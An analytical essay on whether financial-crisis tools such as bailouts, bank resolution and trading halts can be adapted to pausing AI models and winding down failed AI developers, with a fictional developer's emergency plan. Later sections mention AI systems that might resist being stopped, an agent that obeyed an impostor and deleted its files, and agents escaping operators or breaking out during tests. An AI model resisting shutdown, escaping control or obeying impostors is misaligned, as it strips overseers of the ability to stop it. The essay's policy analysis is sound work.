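He also gives three reasons to think a bailout is unlikely. First, governments rescue companies for political reasons, such as the jobs at American carmakers in 2008 and 2009 or the military importance of Lockheed in 1971. OpenAI employs comparatively few people, and a crash would weaken the argument that AI was strategically vital. Second, other companies could use many of OpenAI's assets, especially its data centres. Third, AI is unpopular, so voters might punish a president who rescued it.

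The point about data centres is persuasive for investors, since an owner can find a new tenant in six months. It is less persuasive for customers, because a hospital may need the model tomorrow. Leicht himself finds it hard to see how OpenAI could fail without bringing down much of the industry, because so many other companies have made deals with it.

New Consensus expects the damage to reach the banks too. It cites a $27 billion loan, backed by Meta's lease payments, that the investment firm Blue Owl Capital took out to build a data centre for Meta. It also points out that banks lend to the private funds that finance AI start-ups. If several of these loans defaulted at the same time, officials might rescue an AI company to protect its lenders.

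Sacks's statement is weak evidence of what a government would do in that situation. In 2023, US officials reversed their decision on Silicon Valley Bank's uninsured depositors within two days. Leicht may be right that a planned bailout would be politically toxic, but an unplanned one over a weekend is harder to rule out, particularly if nothing else would keep critical services running.

### Turning a failed developer into a public institute

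New Consensus wants to replace both bailouts and ordinary bankruptcy for important AI companies. A new agency, FDIC-Tech, would take over a company that was failing or likely to fail, remove its managers and keep its services running through a temporary bridge company. It could also order the company not to delete its weights or data, even if a contract required the company to destroy them when it became insolvent.

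A frontier developer would become a public research institute modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, rather than return to private owners. The institute would concentrate on safety research and openly available models, and its board would represent scientists, civil society, government and staff. Academic and nonprofit researchers could apply for access to the model weights under safety rules, and a trust would hold users' data. Failed data centre companies would become public utilities that sold computing power, at lower rates to researchers and small firms.

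The AI industry would pay for the wind-down through a tax on advanced chips and large training runs and through premiums that rose with each company's risk. Shareholders would lose everything, and executives might have to return five years of bonuses. The government would pay only for physical assets, at their current sale value, and for patents and software that had already earned money, minus the company's debts. It would not pay for the brand or expected growth.

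Critics could object that a promise to take over failing companies invites the bailouts it is meant to prevent. This objection is weak for shareholders and executives, who would do at least as badly as in a bankruptcy. It is much stronger for lenders, because New Consensus would have the government assume the company's senior debt, which ranks first for repayment.

Suppose a failed developer has data centres worth $12 billion and proven software worth $3 billion. It owes $20 billion, including $17 billion of senior debt. Its debts exceed its assets by $5 billion, so the shareholders get nothing. In a liquidation, the senior lenders would share at most $15 billion and lose at least $2 billion. If the government instead took on the full $17 billion owed to them, they would lose nothing. Lenders who expected the government to do this would charge risky AI companies less interest and check them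 less carefully.

An industry fund would shift the $2 billion cost from taxpayers to other AI companies, but the lenders would still avoid their loss. The fund might also be short of money when it was needed, since a crash that bankrupted one developer would probably weaken the others that pay into it. And if the government published a list of companies it would take over, lenders would know in advance whose debt was safe.

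The New Consensus plan for banks has a better rule, which gives creditors only what the assets are worth. If the same rule applied to AI companies, the senior lenders in the example would lose their $2 billion, and the objection would be much weaker.

A company that went bankrupt because its models cost more to run than customers would pay would still be unprofitable under a new owner. The institute could charge businesses for access, but it would have to give researchers cheap or free access and could not make mass layoffs. It might need public money every year, which would be a slow bailout of the service even if the investors had lost everything. Protecting customers requires someone to run the model until they can leave, but not permanent state ownership of a research laboratory.

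New Consensus also recommends that important AI companies prepare technical documentation, place copies of their code with a third party and plan how to keep critical connections working. Those preparations would help under almost any owner.

### A sample plan

Larkspur AI is a fictional developer that sells hosted access to one main model, Larkspur 4. Its customers include 60 hospitals. The full service costs $3 million a day to run, and a service for the hospitals alone would cost $400,000. Larkspur has set aside $50 million for a wind-down:

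- $36 million to serve the hospitals for 90 days
- $4 million in retention pay for 40 security and operations staff
- $5 million to guard the weights for two years
- $5 million for lawyers and outside reviewers

Money in an ordinary company account would become part of the bankruptcy estate. Larkspur therefore keeps the funds in a trust for these purposes, with an independent trustee, which should make them harder for creditors to claim.

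If Larkspur 4 is dangerous, the company follows this plan:

| Step | Owner | Deadline after a confirmed danger | Source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend agents and block their internet access | Security engineer on duty | 15 minutes | Operating budget |
| Save logs where the model can't reach them | Head of security | 1 hour | Operating budget |
| Move hospitals to the older Larkspur 3 | Head of operations | 4 hours | Prepaid backup servers |
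| Close all other access and explain the alternatives | Chief executive or deputy | 6 hours | Operating budget |
| Confirm that cloud partners and testers have stopped their copies | General counsel | 24 hours | Operating budget |
| Lock one copy of the weights offline and delete the rest | Head of security and outside custodian | 72 hours | Trust |
| Decide on repair or permanent retirement | Board, after an outside review | 30 days | Trust |

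If Larkspur is running out of money but the model is safe, it follows a different plan. Larkspur 3 would disappear with the company, so the hospitals need a fallback from another provider:

| Step | Owner | Deadline | Source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call a board meeting | Finance chief | The day cash falls to 120 days of costs | Operating budget |
| Open a data room with contracts, licences and privacy policies, but no weights | General counsel | 48 hours after the meeting is called | Operating budget |
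| Sign retention agreements with essential staff | Head of personnel | 7 days after the meeting is called | Trust |
| File for bankruptcy if there is no buyer or new investor | Board | Before cash falls to 60 days of costs | Operating budget |
| Give all customers a closing date | Chief executive | The day of filing | Operating budget |
| Move hospitals to a competitor's reserved servers | Head of operations | 90 days after filing | Trust |
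| Check bidders' security and seek any foreign-investment review | General counsel and outside reviewers | Before the court approves a sale | Trust |
| Hand the weights to the approved buyer, or lock them away | Outside custodian | The day the sale closes or the service ends | Buyer, or trust if there is none |

If both plans apply, the safety plan takes priority. Larkspur 4 stays off, the hospitals use Larkspur 3 until they can move to the competitor, and the custodian doesn't release the weights to any buyer until the outside reviewers agree.

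## Where does the comparison between finance and AI fail?

The plans for the fictional Larkspur AI depend on the company being able to find every copy of its model and on someone carrying out an order to switch it off. Authorities that halt a market or close a bank can usually count on the equivalent, but neither is certain for AI. Other differences between finance and AI also matter, and while some rule out a financial tool altogether, others only change how it would have to work.

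### A copied ledger is worthless, but a copied model works

A copy of a model's weights works as well as the original. Finance is different because a bank deposit is an entry in the bank's records, and whoever controls the official records controls the money. Someone who copies the records learns how much each customer has but can't spend any of it. Trading also depends on central systems, so a few messages can halt a whole market.

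A developer that hosts its own model can control access to it almost as fully as an exchange controls trading. Anthropic received the US government's order at 5:21 p.m. on June 12, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and withdrew both models within hours. But even a hosted model can't be shut off at a single point, because a powerful system runs across many computers. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that companies are therefore testing layers of defences that detect suspicious behaviour, stop the agents and shut down the computing resources they need.

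Licensing a model weakens its developer's control over it. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University study, describes a hypothetical mid-sized firm that licenses a frontier developer's weights, adapts the model for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented capacity in a shared data centre. The licence limits what the firm may build and sell, but it doesn't let the developer operate the resulting agent or switch it off. If the agent then broke into a few hundred organisations, including hospital systems, an order to the developer would not stop it, and officials would have to go to the firm or the data centre.

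Once a model's weights are public or stolen, there may be nobody to send an emergency order to. *The Closing Window* (2026) considers it very likely that a catastrophically dangerous model could run on an unmonitored computer cluster, because frontier models are relatively small. If only a limited group had received the weights, authorities might stop them from spreading further, but verifying that nobody had made another copy would be extremely hard. *Who Can Say No?* adds that when a model is public, there is no company in which to place a supervisor.

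Authorities can still try to stop what people do with the copies. Perez points out that a model only produces output, and ordinary software turns this output into actions such as sending an email. The companies that run this software, or the services it uses, can revoke a password, close an account or cut a connection, whatever the model produces. This can stop a particular agent but can't keep someone else from starting another with the same weights.

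A deployment pause won't work for a model whose weights are public. The nearest substitute is to review the model before its developer publishes the weights. Deciding whether to allow publication is harder than deciding whether to order a halt, because officials have to rely on predictions and test results before the public has used the model.

Open weights can be an advantage in wind-down plans. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that governments need open-weight models because the vendor can't withdraw them. A hospital that runs its own copy would likewise keep its service if the developer went bankrupt, although it would need someone else to maintain the model.

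### Numbers that are hard to audit

A bank's capital must equal its assets minus its debts. A bank that overstates its capital by $1 billion must also overstate its assets or hide debts, which gives an auditor something to look for. Mehta accepts that AI has no such accounting identity. In his example of a research agent, the risk score is the product of the developer's figures for training compute, autonomy and reach, which comes to 3.15 × 10²⁵. If the developer reported an autonomy of 0.50 instead of 0.70, the score would fall to 2.25 × 10²⁵, and the developer would not have to change any other figure.

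Outsiders can use market prices to judge a bank's health for themselves. Anyone could see Silicon Valley Bank's shares collapse the day before it closed. Mehta notes that no market continuously reprices the risk of an AI laboratory. A stock market listing, which *Who Can Say No?* says Anthropic is preparing, would only partly solve this problem. Share prices mostly reflect expected profits, and an ability that makes a model more dangerous might also make it more profitable.

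Traders may disagree about whether a 7 percent fall should halt the market, but they can agree that the fall has happened. The June dispute over an AI jailbreak, by contrast, was partly about how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic said the demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor software flaws that were already known. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, as saying the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic also argued that withdrawing every model with a flaw this narrow would essentially stop all new releases.

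Financial measures are less reliable than this contrast suggests. United Fidelity still looked solvent on paper two months before it failed. Mehta gives another example, the credit-to-GDP gap, which compares lending with the size of the economy and helps regulators decide when banks need extra capital. It can't distinguish a dangerous credit boom from healthy growth in finance. It is still useful because officials have to explain their decisions by referring to a public number. A flawed measure of AI risk could be useful for the same reason.

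Mehta also raises a tougher objection himself, that his scores are estimates built on other estimates, so they could look rigorous and give false assurance. He replies that they are a starting point for trials, which would calibrate them and might prove them wrong. That is a fair defence of running trials, but it doesn't justify a law that automatically stops a model when its score reaches a certain level.

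Some AI activity is easier to measure. For markets where many AI agents trade with each other, *Distributional AGI Safety* suggests monitoring how quickly transactions between agents increase and whether one group is gaining an unusual share of resources. A platform that handled all the transactions could measure both, much as an exchange measures trading. The lack of an equivalent to bank capital rules out a copy of prompt corrective action, with fixed penalties as a company's score worsens, but a pause that starts with a confirmed event would still be possible.

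### Too fast for supervisors?

Mehta also warns that AI capabilities change over weeks to quarters, while credit cycles last for years, so supervisors have less time to judge what is happening. Speed alone doesn't stop a trading halt from working, because the exchanges have already decided what to do. It is a bigger problem for written plans, which go out of date. The largest US banks file a living will every two years. If an AI developer did the same but released a new main model every four months, its plan would be six models out of date by the time the next one was due. Developers would have to update their plans with each major release.

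*Who Can Say No?* proposes a way for outsiders to see whether checking is keeping up with development. For each new generation of models, a developer would publish how long it took to build and how long an independent team with full access needed to review it. The developer would also commit in advance to the checks it must finish before taking the next major step.

No particular value of the comparison signals danger, because a review's length doesn't determine its quality. The paper also predicts that companies will manipulate both figures, for example by starting the building clock late, so it proposes that an independent supervisor keep the clocks and the raw records. Even so, the trend could reveal that a developer keeps training new models before anyone has resolved the problems found in the last one.

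### Losses that money can't repair

Governments can spread financial losses after a crisis, but no payment can bring back someone killed by an AI system's actions or remove published weights from other people's computers. In 2023, US regulators charged other banks for the cost of protecting Silicon Valley Bank's depositors. Much of the money that people lose in a financial crisis also goes to someone else. Knight Capital's losses, for example, were largely gains for the firms on the other side of its trades. Financial crises can still do lasting damage through lost jobs and homes.

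Whether harm can be repaired later affects how much evidence an authority should need before it orders a pause. Suppose that withdrawing a model for a day costs $10 million and, if the danger is real, prevents $1 billion of harm. The withdrawal is worthwhile if the chance of real danger is above 1 percent. If the authority could repair 90 percent of the harm later, waiting would risk only $100 million, and the chance would have to be above 10 percent. Irreparable harm therefore justifies acting on weaker evidence. When the danger comes from publishing a model's weights, the authority can act only before publication.

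A pause can also cause irreversible harm if a hospital relies on the model. But for most users, the provider can restore a hosted model unchanged. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that access to both models returned the day after the government lifted its controls. The risk that a model will cause irreversible harm therefore strengthens the case for pausing a hosted model early, as long as critical customers have a fallback.

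The comparison fails partly because AI has no lender of last resort. Mehta notes that in a bank panic the central bank can supply the financial system with cash, but nobody has a comparable remedy once a misaligned model has spread. A central bank's loans help because they reassure depositors that their bank can pay them, whereas money doesn't change what a model does.

This objection is much weaker against wind-down plans, because a bankrupt developer's immediate problem is a shortage of money. A government could pay for three months of servers, as the Treasury can lend to a failed bank's bridge company. It would need legal authority to do so and limits on who benefited, but not a new kind of remedy.

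### Who would pull the plug?

Colgan and his co-authors asked what would happen if the US government concluded tomorrow that an AI system had escaped its operator's control and that the only way to stop it was to cut the electricity. They found that neither federal nor state officials could do this quickly within the law. Colgan and colleagues treat a power cut as the last of six measures, because it is the least precise and the most costly:

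| Measure | Who would act | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the problem | Developer or the firm using the model | Nobody is watching closely enough |
| Disconnect the agent or revoke its credentials | Developer or cloud company | Nobody knows every account the agent can use |
| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines outside the developer's control |
| Shut down the building | Data centre operator | The operator refuses or doesn't respond |
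| Force a network disconnection | Internet and data centre companies | Officials must reach many private firms, and may lack suitable legal powers |
| Cut the power | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent has moved to computers abroad |

Officials would be most likely to want a power cut if a moderately dangerous system was running on machines they could identify and earlier measures had failed. They might ignore the legal obstacles in a catastrophe, but in a serious case short of that, they would probably have to go through the courts if the companies refused to act. A court order could force a data centre to comply, but getting one would take time, whereas Title II gives the court only 24 hours to decide.

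Finding the right building could also be difficult. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the sites that could run a dangerous system are smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could train it. Banks need a licence, and their supervisors already know where they operate. Backup power is another obstacle to a shutdown, and Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which data centres kept running after losing their grid connection.

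The legal uncertainty extends beyond electricity to the export controls the government used in June. Rozenshtein thinks the Commerce Department probably sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter. These letters can impose an export licence requirement immediately, and the department had previously used them to block sales of advanced chips to China. But it is far from clear that using a model remotely counts as an export. In January, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to foreign remote access. Anthropic obeyed the order, so no court had to settle the question, though a company that refused could have forced a court to do so.

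A capable AI system might also resist being stopped, which a stock exchange or a bank's ledger can't do. An agent can obey the wrong person, too. Perez describes one that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had posed as its owner. An AI system therefore needs a reliable way to verify who sent a stop command.

These findings weaken the case for a deployment pause less than they first appear to. Colgan and colleagues deliberately leave out controls on the model itself, which in most cases the developer would use long before anyone considered cutting the power. The UK's AI Security Institute ended its test runs within an hour of the alarm in July. Axios reports that since the Hugging Face incident OpenAI wants to go further, with "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues" that wouldn't have to wait for an official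 or a judge.

Under present law, the government can't rely on cutting the power as a quick backstop. It could still order a pause, but this would depend on the developer's cooperation. Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to stop it. Their criticism applies to the AI Kill Switch Act, which relies on the company to carry out the order.

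### Home and host countries

A bank that operates in several countries has a home supervisor for the whole group and host supervisors for its foreign businesses. Host supervisors have power over the bank because it usually needs their permission to operate and keeps staff and assets in their countries. The Basel Committee, made up of central banks and supervisors from 28 jurisdictions, sets common standards, which each country's authorities apply. This arrangement doesn't guarantee cooperation in a crisis, but the authorities know which of their foreign counterparts to contact.

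An AI developer can serve a country over the internet without a local office or data centre, which leaves most of the power with the developer's home government. The June order cut off Anthropic's customers around the world, whose own governments had no say. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. According to Perez, OpenAI complied under protest, although the request rested only on voluntary agreements.

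A host country can stop a service more easily than it can preserve one. The European Commission can have a model withdrawn from the EU market, but it can't make an American company keep the model running for European hospitals. A host bank supervisor can seize local assets to protect local depositors. An AI regulator could protect local users this way only if the country had a copy of the weights and the computers and staff to run it. A wind-down plan for a developer with foreign customers would have to arrange a fallback for them in advance.

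An American order would have limited effect on foreign developers. It might stop US cloud companies from offering a Chinese model, but it wouldn't reach servers in China or copies people had already downloaded. An agent could also keep running on computers outside US jurisdiction.

Mehta proposes copying the Basel approach. Countries would agree on minimum standards and a shared format for reporting incidents, recognise each other's supervision, and use export controls against countries that tried to benefit without taking part. He thinks full agreement is unrealistic, but that common standards in the United States, the EU and one other major jurisdiction would help a great deal. Such standards would help authorities warn each other and coordinate pauses by willing companies, but would do much less about a developer whose government refused to join.

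*Who Can Say No?* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, considers the more ambitious forms of global agreement unlikely. It also points out that the United States and the Soviet Union, though rivals, agreed to inspections of each other's missile sites in 1987. But inspectors can count missiles, whereas it is extremely hard to prove that nobody has kept another copy of a model. Governments can pause hosted models within their own jurisdictions without an international agreement, but a worldwide halt would need one, along with much better ways to check compliance.

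### Powers that nobody has practised using

American regulators have closed hundreds of banks since 2008 and get some practice even in quiet years. No government has comparable experience of pausing AI models or closing a frontier developer. Mehta acknowledges that supervisors needed decades of regulatory reporting before they could measure how closely the largest banks depended on each other, and that nobody has equivalent data for AI companies.

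Experience with small failures doesn't guarantee that officials will act in a large one. *Who Can Say No?* notes that the Swiss regulator raised concerns about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest. The paper calls a stop power that nobody has used or tested "a claim, not a fact". It says developers should show that they have stopped something or have tested their ability to do so with independent observers present. If they have done neither, they should admit it.

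Exercises could provide some of the missing practice. Mehta proposes simulating an insider's attempt to steal an AI agent, a compromise of a company's training systems, and a sudden jump in ability at several laboratories. One team would play the attackers and another the defenders. Observers would measure how quickly the defenders assessed the reports, how long the intrusion lasted, whether people adopted the recommended protections, and how well the company disclosed what had happened. Mehta would then compare the results with a response under existing arrangements.

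Such practice helped the FDIC in 2023, when it had to set up two bridge banks in a weekend. An AI exercise could likewise reveal problems before they cause harm in a real emergency, such as an out-of-date contact list, a backup model that can't handle a hospital's requests, or a cloud company that doesn't recognise an official's authority to give an order.

An exercise is much weaker evidence of whether officials would accept the consequences of a real shutdown. The Swiss authorities had a bail-in ready in 2023 and still chose not to use it. An official in an AI exercise doesn't face furious customers or a company threatening to sue. Exercises also can't confirm that Mehta's thresholds are set correctly, because a team can respond quickly to an unnecessary warning.

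Realistic exercises are riskier for AI than for banks. Bank officials can rehearse a closure on paper without causing a run, unless the news leaks. Testing whether staff can contain a capable AI agent requires running one, and nearly all the known AI break-ins of 2026 began during tests. Staff can practise making decisions and reaching their contacts without a live model. Before any test that includes one, the operators need to check the test environment's internet connections and make sure they can shut the environment down from outside.

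The June withdrawal, the closest thing yet to a full rehearsal, showed that a developer could take its newest models away from everyone and later bring them back. But Anthropic cooperated, had enough money, and could offer its customers older models in the meantime. Nobody has tried a withdrawal with a company that refuses or has run out of cash.
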